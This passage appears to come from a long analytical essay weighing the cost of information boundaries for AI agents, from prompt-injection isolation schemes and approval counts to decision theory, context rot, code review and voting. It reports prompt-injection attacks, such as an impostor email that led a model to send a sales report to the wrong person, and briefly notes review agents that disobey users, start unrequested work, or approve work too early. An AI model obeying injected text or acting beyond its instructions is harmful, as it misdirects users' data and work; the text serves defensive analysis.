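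The capability loss is much greater when the planner can see almost nothing. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, where menus and buttons appear alongside text from strangers. On one set of tasks containing attacks, an unprotected agent completed 95.4% of the ordinary work, while a version of CaMeL that planned without seeing the screen completed 18.5%. Their own system, which shows the planner the parts of the screen that strangers can't write to, completed 86.2%. The attacks succeeded 46.2% of the time against the unprotected agent and never against the other two.

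The improved system also lets the planner use a value from untrusted data once software has verified it, a step called endorsement. For example, a user asks for a package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A component that hasn't seen the post works out the expected name from trusted sources, and ordinary code checks whether the two names match. An attacker can make the check fail but can't get a name of their own choosing through it. Software could similarly check a supplier's new bank details against details the company had obtained independently.

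Many values an agent needs appear only in untrusted data. Seip and colleagues mention a user who asks for a laptop that meets a condition the agent can check only in the seller's description. On two sets of tasks without attacks, their system completed 30.6% of the first and 50.5% of the second, while the unprotected agent completed 58.3% and 90.9%. Isolation also blocks genuine approvals, such as a manager's emailed permission to pay.

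Another way to recover performance is to let permissions grow during the task. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL, running on the model Qwen3-max, stopped every attack in the single-agent test that MultiAgentDojo is based on. But it also cut completed tasks from 66.3% to 43.1% and took 12.95 times as long. ToolFence starts with permissions derived from the user's request and uses a separate model to review any others the agent turns out to need. It also stopped every attack, but completed 64.3% of the tasks and took 1.63 times as long. Attackers can exploit this flexibility by making a harmful step look necessary. On a harder test, in which the attack unfolded over many steps, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against ToolFence, compared with 35.2% against CaMeL.

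### Weighing the protection against its cost

The fall in attack success from 12.9% to 0.0% comes mostly from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any isolation, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Full isolation therefore reduced measured attack success by 1.5 points for Fable 5, while lowering its task success on AssetOpsBench by 20.5 points. GPT-5.5 lost 8.0 points of task success with no measured security gain.

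Points of security and points of task success aren't worth the same, however. Let p be the share of tasks that contain an attack, a the share of those attacks that succeed without isolation, and L the loss from each success. Let c be the drop in the share of tasks completed, and v the cost of each additional failure. Isolation pays for itself if

p × a × L > c × v

For Fable 5 on MultiAgentDojo, with its refusals counted as failures, a was 1.5% and c was 16.5%. If one invoice in a thousand contains an attack, a successful attack has to cost 11,000 times as much as a failed task before isolation is worthwhile. A company that pays a clerk $5 to handle each failed invoice would break even at a loss of $55,000 per successful attack. If attackers found a method that worked half the time, the break-even loss would fall to $1,650.

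So the decision depends heavily on a, and a fixed set of attacks estimates it poorly. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's 0% does not show general resistance, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale testing. They cite a public competition in which all 13 models proved vulnerable and between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The participants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, and stronger models have appeared since. Seip and colleagues tried ten attacks they considered hard on two newer models with the normal safeguards on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, but Claude Sonnet 5 was fooled twice, both times by an email from an impostor, and sent a sales report to the wrong person.

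For a strong model doing low-stakes work, the measured security benefit of isolation doesn't justify the measured loss in capability. Isolation is easier to justify when a single successful attack would be very damaging, as with the payment tool, because its protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks nobody has tried yet.

### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these leave out a major benefit of information-flow control, which is that people have to approve fewer of an agent's actions. Companies usually require a person to approve each consequential action, which takes time and may not work well. Willison predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Li and colleagues note that people accept the vast majority of approval requests. If information-flow control can establish that no untrusted data influenced an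 action, nobody needs to approve that action as a defence against injection.

To measure this, Kolluri and colleagues count the approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes. They also calculate

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals ÷ all tasks

where TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no human help. Earlier studies, they say, compared the TCR@0 of a protected agent with the completion rate of an unprotected one, which could act freely only because the test ignored the need for approval. The comparison in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* has the same form, since its unprotected agents ran without approvals.

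They tested several agents on the same single-agent benchmark that Li and colleagues used, requiring the unprotected agent to get approval for every consequential action. With the model o3-mini, the unprotected agent needed about 48 approvals over the whole benchmark. Adding labels and rules reduced this to 32, and Fides, which also hides untrusted text in variables, needed 19, with similar completion rates. Without any approvals, the unprotected agent could finish only 24.3% of tasks, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 59.1% for Prudentia, a newer system that tells the planner the rules so it can plan around them.

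Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent will do all ten. That saves nine interruptions, but the user has to read the email carefully, because the agent would also do any job an attacker had added to the list.

These savings apply only to approvals that guard against attacks. A planner can still misunderstand a request or make up a figure, and labels don't detect either mistake, so a company may want a person to approve large payments anyway. The counts also assume the person approves every action needed for the task and stops every harmful one.

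A low number of approvals can also mean that a system isn't checking enough. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared protections for web-browsing agents on five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5. One earlier defence, which checks only data moving between websites, asked for 0.22 approvals per completed task. SPIDES, which applies information-flow control to each part of a page, asked for 1.84. In a worst-case test, the attacker chose the model's response whenever the model had read untrusted text. Between 53% and 73% of attacks succeeded against the earlier defence, and none succeeded against SPIDES. Agents using SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary tasks.

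That is a much better balance than CaMeL achieved on a computer screen, but it relies on labels supplied by websites. The 28 websites in the test were artificial, and 16 of them, including every site where the user had an account, labelled which parts of each page were trustworthy and who could read them. The operators of real websites would have to add such labels and keep them accurate. If an operator labelled customer reviews as trustworthy, the planner would read whatever an attacker posted there.

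## What withheld information is worth

Tests like those on CaMeL measure how much a boundary reduces one system's performance on one set of tasks. Decision theory lets us calculate the loss in advance, from how often each situation arises and how good or bad each decision would be in it. The calculation also shows how a boundary can do great harm even when each item behind it looks useless on its own.

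### Calculating the cost for one agent

The capability cost of a context boundary is the agent's expected performance with the information minus its expected performance without it:

C = E[performance with the information] − E[performance without it]

"Expected" means averaged over all the cases the agent might meet, weighted by how likely each one is. The boundary makes the agent worse at its task if C is positive and better if C is negative.

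There is a standard formula for an ideal agent, one that always makes the best decision its information allows. Suppose the agent sees A, which might be one document or several, and then makes a decision d. The payoff u(d, e) also depends on a fact e that the agent may not know, such as whether an invoice is genuine. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, define the value of A in a way that amounts to

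V(A) = E[ max over d of E[ u(d, e) | A ] ]

The inner part is a decision's average payoff given what A turned out to contain, and the agent picks the decision with the highest average. The outer average covers everything A might have contained. If the agent keeps A and a boundary withholds B, the capability cost is V(A and B) − V(A).

Take the planning agent in the invoice system. Suppose one invoice in ten is fraudulent. Paying a genuine invoice is worth 10 to the company, paying a fraudulent one costs it 100, and holding an invoice is worth 0. Without the supplier's history, the agent can't tell the two kinds apart, and paying would be worth

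0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

on average. The best choice is to hold every invoice, for a value of 0. Now suppose the history reveals which invoices are fraudulent. The agent pays the genuine ones and holds the rest:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Withholding the history therefore costs 9 per invoice, which the company would have to weigh against the risk of a leak.

The value of the history depends on how common fraud is. Without it, paying is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is below 1 in 11.

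| Fraudulent invoices | Best choice without the history | Value without it | Value with it | Capability cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Pay all | 8.9 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 5% | Pay all | 4.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 10% | Hold all | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | Hold all | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The capability cost is highest when, without the withheld information, paying an invoice and holding it are about equally good. The kind of harm also changes around that point. When 10% of invoices are fraudulent, the restricted agent holds every invoice, and genuine suppliers soon complain. When 5% are, it pays every invoice, and the payments to fraudsters look like all the others. The capability cost is lower at 5%, but the company is less likely to notice it.

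Information has value only if it could change a decision. Suppose the history showed only that half the invoices had a 9.5% chance of being fraudulent and the other half a 10.5% chance. The agent would hold them all anyway, so the history would be worth nothing, even though it gives accurate information about fraud.

An actual agent may lose more or less than the ideal one. An agent that would have overlooked the history loses nothing when the company withholds it. If an agent responds to the missing history by paying every invoice, it loses 1 per invoice instead of earning 9, so the cost of withholding rises to 10. The formula shows what the information could be worth, but finding out how much of that value a particular model would have used requires a test.

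### Why an ideal agent never does worse with more

An ideal agent can always ignore extra information, so its best result with the information is at least as good as its best result without it. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

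Chen and Waggoner use the shape of a graph to prove that new information can't lower the agent's best average payoff. If p is the agent's estimate of the chance of fraud, that payoff is the larger of 0 and 10 − 110p. Its graph slopes down to 0 at p = 1/11 and then stays flat, so it is convex, meaning that it only bends upwards. New information raises the estimate for some invoices and lowers it for others, but the estimates still average 10%. Because the graph is convex, the average payoff at the new estimates can't be lower than the payoff at p = 10%, which is 0. With the full history, the estimate becomes 0 for nine invoices in ten, where the payoff is 10, and 100% for the tenth, where the payoff is 0, so the average payoff is 9.

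The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result about any two sources of information. One source is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when someone could produce the second from the first by deleting, blurring or adding random errors, without knowing anything more about the facts. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this garbling. In *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), he showed that a garbled source is never more useful than the original. He could prove the converse only for cases with two possible states of the world, but he proved the general theorem in 1953.

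Most context boundaries are garblings. Seeing two things is more informative than seeing one of them, as the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes, so a context with a document removed can't be better for an ideal agent than the full one. A sanitised release is also a garbling. Suppose software converts each supplier's history into a warning flag that appears on 80% of fraudulent invoices and 10% of genuine ones. The agent pays only the invoices without a flag:

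0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 6.1

The flag recovers about two-thirds of the history's value of 9 while revealing much less about the supplier. By Blackwell's theorem, no flag that software computes from the history alone could be worth more than 9.

The theorem does not rank every pair of sources. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) gives an example with three possible states, where one source reveals whether the first state holds and the other reveals whether the third does. Each source is better than the other for some decisions. A company that replaces one document with another therefore has to know which decisions the agent will use the new one for.

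Delay can create such a swap when a company holds information for review, so that an agent has to choose between an old report on everything and a current report on part of it. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (Moeller and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares two ways to estimate the current average of two sensors whose readings vary independently. One uses a current reading from a single sensor, and the other uses older readings from both. If T is the time over which an old reading's predictive weight falls to about 37%, the single current reading gives a better estimate once the pair is older than about 0.35T. For two bank balances with a T of ten hours, one current balance would be more useful than a complete report more than about three and a half hours old. An ideal agent that had both the old report and the current balance would do at least as well as with either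 alone.

### Teams with a common goal

When several agents work on a task, the value of information also depends on which of them has it. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory to study this problem. A team, as Radner (2018) defines it, is a group of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, explains that the problem is to choose everyone's decision rules together, in advance, so as to get the best expected outcome. A rule can use only the information its own agent will have. For two agents that see A₁ and A₂ and follow rules r₁ and r₂, the value is

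V(A₁, A₂) = max over r₁ and r₂ of E[ u(r₁(A₁), r₂(A₂), e) ]

The capability cost of an information boundary between agents is the amount by which it lowers the best result they can achieve together. This model suits many AI systems, because a developer writes every agent's instructions before the work begins and wants them all to serve one goal.

In Arrow's example, each manager knows only their own stock of one resource. Making a product takes one unit of every resource, and each manager can put unused stock to a less valuable purpose. Suppose there are two managers, each equally likely to have 1 unit or 3, and a unit of the product is worth 1 while an unused unit is worth 0.3. If both managers can see both stocks, each contributes the smaller of the two amounts, and the average result is worth 1.8. If each sees only their own stock, the best they can do is always contribute 1 unit each,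 which yields an average of 1.6. No contributed unit is wasted, but the team makes only one unit of the product even when both managers have enough for three. Better instructions can't recover the missing 0.2 while the information is divided this way.

Dividing information costs more when the agents' decisions affect one another more. Moeller and Krishnamachari calculate this for agents that share a resource. For instance, two paying agents might draw on one cash balance. Each decides how far to depart from its usual spending and knows only what its own suppliers need. Let q be the weight on the cost of each agent's own departure, and γ the weight on the cost of their combined departure. If the two sets of needs are independent and vary equally, the share of the value of full information that the agents lose by seeing only their own needs is

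γ² / (q + γ)²

They lose nothing when there is no shared cost, 25% when the weights are equal, and 83% when the shared cost has ten times the weight.

### Two coins

The loss can be total even when each missing item is worthless on its own. Suppose two agents each see one fair coin, and one of them must say whether the coins match. The team earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without seeing either coin, the answering agent would be right half the time. Seeing only its own coin doesn't help, because the other coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails. If it sees both coins, it is always right.

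| What the deciding agent sees | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Neither coin | 0.5 |
| First coin only | 0.5 |
| Second coin only | 0.5 |
| Both coins | 1 |

Chen and Waggoner use an equivalent puzzle to illustrate complements, pieces of information that become more valuable when the agent has the others. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) works out the same case for forecasts penalized by the square of their error. Neither signal alone improves the score, but the two together improve it by 1/4, which removes the error completely.

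Bank details work in much the same way. Suppose every genuine invoice shows the supplier's registered account number and every fraudulent one shows some other number. An agent that sees only the invoice or only the register can't tell whether the invoice is fraudulent, so either number alone is worth 0. An agent that sees both can compare them, which makes the pair worth the full 9.

A need-to-know test can reject every item that matters if it is applied to each item separately. Suppose a security officer asks of each item whether the planning agent would make better decisions if it had that item as well. The answer is no for both the number on the invoice and the number in the register, so the officer withholds both. The officer has applied the rule correctly each time, but the company loses 9 per invoice.

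An officer who starts from full access and tests each removal separately avoids this mistake but can make the opposite one. Suppose two files contain the same fraud warning. Removing either file doesn't hurt the agent's performance while the other remains, so the officer would remove both, and the agent would lose the warning. Chen and Waggoner call such pieces of information substitutes, because each adds less when the agent already has the other.

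Testing every combination of documents quickly becomes impractical, since 20 documents form more than a million sets. Chen and Waggoner prove that if the documents are substitutes, a fast algorithm can find a selection worth at least 63% of the best one within a budget. If they are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best value without testing an exponential number of combinations in the worst case. Suppose an agent may read ten of the 20 documents, each containing a single 0 or 1, and the right decision depends on whether ten particular documents together contain an odd number of 1s. The other 184,755 selections of ten are worthless, and testing them gives no hint of which one to try next.

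This result applies to someone who knows only how well each combination scores. An accountant knows that account numbers are meant to be compared, and so would release both or neither. The company could also have ordinary software compare the numbers and tell the planning agent only whether they match. That one bit is worth the full 9, without the agent seeing either number.

### Why planning becomes harder

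Team theory assumes that someone can find the best set of rules, but dividing the information makes that search much harder. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard even for a single round of decisions. No known method stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares how hard it is to plan for agents that share all their information with how hard it is when each agent has only its own observations. The tasks it studies take several steps, and each action changes the situation and earns a reward.

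| What the agents know | Complexity | What that means for planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full situation, shared by all | P-complete | Time grows as a polynomial, such as n³, in the size of the problem |
| Part of the situation, shared by all | PSPACE-complete | Memory grows as a polynomial, but time probably grows exponentially |
| Each of two or more agents has only its own observations | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time method exists, and time probably grows doubly exponentially |

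"Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. When n is 10, an exponential function such as 2ⁿ equals 1,024, while a doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ equals a number with 309 digits.

With three or more agents, the problem is NEXP-complete, as in the last row, even if their combined observations would reveal the full situation. If the same agents could share everything at every step without penalty, they would face the easy problem in the first row.

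An agent that plans alone can find the best action for each possible history separately. In a team with divided information, the best action for one agent depends on what the other will do, which depends on observations the first agent can't see. The planner therefore has to choose both agents' complete rules together.

Bernstein and colleagues prove the result with a puzzle about tiling a very large grid. Each of two agents sees the position of one square and names a tile for it. They avoid a penalty only if they name the same tile when they have the same square, and compatible tiles when their squares are neighbours. Since neither knows which square the other has, they have to agree beforehand on a tiling of the whole grid. If they could talk after seeing their squares, they would only need to find two tiles that fit.

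These are worst cases, and many practical problems are easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes of problem that range in difficulty down to P, including some in which the agents' actions and observations don't affect one another. They also found that adding communication left the worst-case difficulty unchanged in every class they studied, so a message channel alone may not make planning easy. Difficulty drops sharply when agents share everything all the time without penalty.

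These results mean that a developer can't count on finding the best instructions for agents that see different things. A divided system may therefore fall short of the best result its information allows, and that shortfall adds to the value of the withheld information. The results don't predict how long an agent will take or how often it will fail, because language models don't search for perfect plans.

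### When more information can hurt

The guarantee for ideal agents holds only under conditions that AI systems often fail to meet. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion of Good's proof "clearly false" when it is stated without restriction.

Getting information can leave someone worse off if it changes something else that affects the outcome, which can happen when other people know what an agent knows. Suppose a company faces a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 and would pay up to 12 to avoid the risk. An insurer offers cover for 11, so the company gains 1 by buying it. The company then installs an agent that can predict the loss but not prevent it, and the insurer finds out. The insurer now expects the company to buy cover only when a loss is coming, so it withdraws the offer. The company has to bear the risk itself and loses the gain of 1 that insurance gave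 it. If the insurer had not known about the agent, the company could have bought cover only when it needed it.

Having an opponent isn't enough to cause this. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) considers contests in which one team's gain is the other's loss. If the opponent's information stays the same, a team that plans perfectly never does better with a garbled version of its own information. In the insurance example, by contrast, both sides stood to gain from a deal.

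Another condition fails when an adversary writes the information. Blackwell defined a source of information as a fixed set of probabilities for what an observer will see in each possible state of the world. A fraudster can change those probabilities. Suppose the wording of an email currently reveals every fraud, and reading it is worth 9 per invoice. Once fraudsters learn to copy the genuine wording, an agent that still trusts it will pay every invoice and lose 1 on average, whereas an agent that never saw the emails would hold every invoice and lose nothing. An ideal agent that knew about the change would disregard the wording. Prompt injection is worse because it attacks the agent's ability to disregard text, and the proof depends on that ability.

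The theorem also assumes that the agent makes the best use of whatever it learns. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that under other decision rules, more informative data can lead to worse results. Suppose 90% of both genuine and fake invoices have a tidy letterhead. An ideal agent would ignore the letterhead and hold every invoice. An agent that takes a tidy letterhead as a sign of honesty would pay those 90% and lose 0.9 per invoice on average. For that agent, hiding the letterhead improves results, with a capability cost of −0.9. Limited attention can have the same effect, because a language model may miss the one relevant fact in a long context.

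## When an agent does better knowing less

Language models are worse than the ideal agent in Blackwell's theorem at ignoring unhelpful information, so a context boundary sometimes improves their performance. Withholding information can also help when one agent checks another's work or when several agents vote on an answer.

### Long and distracting contexts

Developers use the term "context rot" for the decline in a model's performance as its context grows. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length alone causes it in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted filler between the facts and the question in short arithmetic, general-knowledge and programming problems. In a separate run, they asked the models to copy out the facts and the question exactly, to check that the models could still find them. When filler brought each problem to 30,000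 tokens, the small model Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

Even blank space made models perform worse. One problem stated that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and a request for x3. The model wrote that x2 equals 100, then three lines later that it couldn't answer without the value of x2. Some commercial models were less affected. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems and 1 point on general knowledge, while Gemini gained 6 points on the maths.

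*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that length is the main cause. In its 126,473 trials on five models, with contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, neutral text did little damage, and one very small model lost nothing from 32,000 tokens of it. But a single statement that gave a rival value for the requested fact multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. Attention is the weighting that determines how much each earlier token influences the next. The share of attention that stayed on the evidence explained 35–58% of the variation in losses, compared with 2–8% for length.

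The two papers test somewhat different abilities. *Length Is Cheap* measures whether a model retrieves a stated value, while most of Du and colleagues' problems also require the model to work something out. For the invoice system, the newer result suggests that a hundred unrelated newsletters might do less harm than one old email with a supplier's previous account number. But a conflict between two account numbers is also the company's best evidence of fraud, so deleting whatever confuses the model could delete that evidence.

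Larger models also do worse when given more text from ordinary documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models' answers to questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median drop in accuracy at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points. Three large Llama models lost more than 25 points each, and one model lost nothing. Much of the decline came from invented answers about things the documents never mentioned. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of such answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

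The decline also varies between models of similar strength. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test in which models build web pages over a long conversation, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro continued to perform fairly well as the context passed 100,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 started well, but its performance then dropped sharply. Cutting its context window, even to 10,000 tokens, improved its later work.

Newer models still have the problem, at least during long web searches. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) studied four leading open models: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5. As failed searches piled up in the context, the models increasingly gave up, or gave wrong answers that their reasoning marked as uncertain, long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, this happened in 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs.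 Telling the model to keep searching reduced the figure only to 57.8%.

Removing the record of failed searches worked better. When subagents did some of the searching and returned only summaries, Qwen3.5's average score over three benchmarks rose from 54.4% to 64.9%, and GLM-4.7's from 51.8% to 57.5%. The systems with subagents also searched for longer. On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 made 57 tool calls per question instead of 22, so part of the gain came from extra work that the shorter context made possible. For GLM-4.7, having the main agent periodically summarise its own record worked better than using subagents.

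Xia and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, because their makers usually hide the reasoning the analysis needed. The strongest models may therefore be less affected. Developers would have to measure the effect on the model they use.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives an example of deliberately keeping irrelevant information out of an agent's context. A customer tells a support agent that an order isn't working. If the agent looks up the order itself, more than 2,000 tokens of past purchases and shipping details stay in its context while it diagnoses the fault. A subagent can instead read the full history and return the order's status and purchase date in 50 to 100 tokens.

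Anthropic recommends this when a lookup produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them are irrelevant to the main task, and the developer can specify what to extract. The last condition matters most. If the fault comes from an incompatible adapter the customer bought a month earlier, a summary with only the status and date omits the cause. The support agent can still find it if the developer lets it query the order history again. Extra agents also cost money, since Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks.

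### Reviewing code without its history

Cognition, the company that makes the programming agent Devin, used to advise against dividing work among agents. In June 2025 its co-founder Walden Yan published the post *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* quotes the post's central argument: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results."

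In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan explained the problem with the example of building a copy of Flappy Bird. One subagent builds the background and another draws the bird. Each knows only what the main agent told it, so the first may produce scenery that looks like Mario while the second draws a bird from a different game. Yan recommended letting subagents see everything the main agent had seen and done, and preferably having them work one after another.

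Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working* (Cognition, 22 April 2026), Yan reported that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. According to the summary on Cognition's blog, "a narrower class works", in which only one agent writes and the others contribute intelligence. This keeps the earlier objection to agents that make conflicting changes but drops the rule that every agent should see everything.

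The clearest exception to that rule is code review. After Devin writes a set of changes, a second agent, Devin Review, examines them without seeing Devin's conversation or reasoning. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a detailed summary of the post, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, about 58% of them severe, such as logic errors and security holes. Further rounds of review often find more bugs.

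Cognition gives two main reasons for starting the reviewer with a clean context. First, by the time Devin finishes, it may have worked for hours and filled its context with files, commands and abandoned ideas. The reviewer starts with only the changes and reads whatever other code it needs. Second, the reviewer has to reason backwards from the code without the specification, so it can question choices Devin took for granted. If the user asked for an insecure design, for instance, Devin may simply have built it.

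These figures show that the reviewer finds bugs the writer missed, but not whether it finds more than a reviewer with the full history would, because Cognition doesn't report that comparison. They also leave out how many false alarms the reviewer raises. According to Cognition's documentation, Devin Review labels bugs itself, so the 58% may be the tool's own grading.

Without the history, the reviewer doesn't know what the user asked for, so it may report a deliberate choice as a bug. Devin, which has the user's instructions, therefore filters the reviewer's findings. ZenML reports that without this step, the agents could get stuck in a loop, disobey the user or start work nobody requested.

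Cognition does the opposite when a smaller model asks a stronger one for advice during a task. It found that giving the stronger model a copy of the smaller one's whole context worked well, because a selection might leave out something the adviser needed. A reviewer can judge much of the code by reading and testing it, but an adviser has to understand the agent's situation, even if the same model fills both roles.

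Anthropic likewise recommends using agents that check finished work without knowing how another agent produced it. These agents still need the requirements and a way to run the tests. Limiting what they know about the earlier work doesn't prevent their most common failure, which is approving the work after one or two tests have passed.

### Independent votes

Suppose three agents each judge whether an invoice is genuine, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

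0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. Now suppose that half the time the second and third agents simply copy the first, and otherwise they judge independently. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, but the errors now have a correlation of 0.5, and the majority is right in

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.896 = 84.8%

of cases. Adding more agents helps much less when they copy.

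| Correlation between errors | 3 agents | 11 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.6% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Eleven agents that copy one another's answers half the time do slightly worse than three that never copy. Hiding each agent's answer from the others prevents copying, but the agents can still share errors if they are the same model or read the same misleading email.

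Voting can still help when the agents are copies of one model. Xia and colleagues ran each search question several times, separately, and took the most common answer. Qwen3.5 averaged 64.9% this way, compared with 54.4% for single runs. The average rose to 69.4% when they first discarded runs that gave up or ended in an uncertain answer. The drawback is that every extra run repeats the whole search.

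Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DarkForest*, built a system around independent answers. Three agents answer the same question without seeing one another's work. Software groups matching answers and gives each group a score:

score = R × Σ α × ρ × δ × (0.5 + c)

The sum runs over the agents that gave that answer. For each agent, α is its accuracy on earlier examples, ρ is a penalty for badly formatted output, δ is a discount for agents whose errors tend to coincide, and c is its confidence, from 0 to 1. R is how often that combination of agents has been right when they agreed. A final agent, the coordinator, then receives the question, the candidate answers and a short summary of the scores, but normally not the agents' reasoning. If the coordinator rejects an answer that has very strong support, the software can overrule the coordinator.

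Suppose two agents with 60% accuracy call an invoice genuine, and a third with 80% accuracy calls it fraudulent. Past tests show the first two make similar mistakes, so each has a δ of 0.5. If everything else is equal, "genuine" scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 and "fraudulent" scores 0.8. A plain majority vote would choose "genuine".

On a set of competition maths problems, DarkForest answered 76.8% correctly, while a debate in which the agents read and responded to one another's reasoning reached 57.4%. DarkForest also learned each agent's reliability from examples with known answers, so independence may not explain the whole gap. Self-Consistency, which takes an unweighted vote over separate answers, is a better comparison. It reached 71.8% on the maths problems and beat debate on five of the six benchmarks.

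On some tasks, other methods scored slightly higher than DarkForest. DarkForest scored 39.9% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 40.4% for Self-Consistency, and 68% on legal tasks, compared with 69% for a method in which agents discuss their answers. On programming, it scored 84%, compared with 86% for a system that passed the agents' work between them, perhaps because agents can reuse parts of a partly correct program. All the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Stronger models may be better at rejecting persuasive mistakes, so discussion might do less harm.

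### Why a security boundary is different

In the successful cases, the agent could either get the missing information or do its job without it. A support agent can repeat a lookup, and Cognition's reviewer can open other files. An agent that votes doesn't need to see the other votes, because the coordinator compares them. A developer who removes material to improve performance can also restore it if scores fall.

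A restriction imposed for security gives no such assurance. Security officers withhold information because disclosing it would do harm, and information that could do harm is often useful. The company's fraud file is sensitive partly because it shows how the company recognises impostors, which the planning agent needs to know. The agent can't request the file and may not know it exists.

Both effects can occur at once. Suppose 1% of invoices are fraudulent and, as before, paying a genuine invoice is worth 10, paying a fraudulent one costs 100 and holding an invoice is worth 0. With the whole fraud file in its context, the planning agent holds every fraudulent invoice, but the extra material also leads it to hold 10% of genuine ones. Without the file, it holds only 2% of genuine invoices but pays every fraudulent one.

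| What the planning agent sees | Correct decisions | Value per invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole fraud file | 90.1% | 8.91 |
| Nothing from the file | 97.0% | 8.70 |
| Only the relevant note, if there is one | 98.0% | 9.70 |

Withholding the file raises the share of correct decisions by 6.9 points but lowers the value of those decisions by 0.21 per invoice. A small test could miss this harm entirely, because 50 randomly chosen invoices, the same number as the tasks in AOrchestra's comparison, would have a 60% chance of including no fraud.

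## When the parts hold the answer but do not combine it

A coordination failure happens when the parts of a system do not combine the information they have between them, such as when a payment goes to an impostor despite a warning in the fraud file. An information boundary can cause one directly by blocking a fact that one part needs. But many happen between people or agents who were free to tell each other what they knew, because dividing information creates a need to communicate, and communication often fails.

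### How a fact gets lost

Once a system has divided its information, a fact can improve a decision elsewhere only if someone shares it, and the recipient notices that it matters and combines it with the other facts relevant to the decision.

With the email that asks for payment to a new bank account, today if possible, the reading agent may leave out the urgency because the form it fills in has no field for it. If the form has a field for remarks, the planning agent may receive the word "urgent" among twenty other details and give it no weight. Or it may notice both the urgency and the new account number, find an innocent explanation for each, and never consider that together they fit a known kind of fraud.

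The chance that a fact does its work is the product of the chances at each stage:

P(fact is used) = P(shared) × P(noticed, if shared) × P(combined, if noticed)

If each of three stages works 80% of the time, the fact reaches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the decisions that need it. Improving a stage that already works well does little. If the reading agent passes on the urgency one time in ten and the planning agent always handles it perfectly when it does, a more capable planning agent will still miss it nine times in ten.

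### The search for Hazmi and Mihdhar

Every stage failed at some point in the US government's handling of Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, two of the al Qaeda hijackers of 11 September 2001. The 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, traced who had known what about the two men. Three agencies held most of the facts: the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications; the CIA, which gathers intelligence abroad; and the FBI, which investigates terrorism inside the United States.

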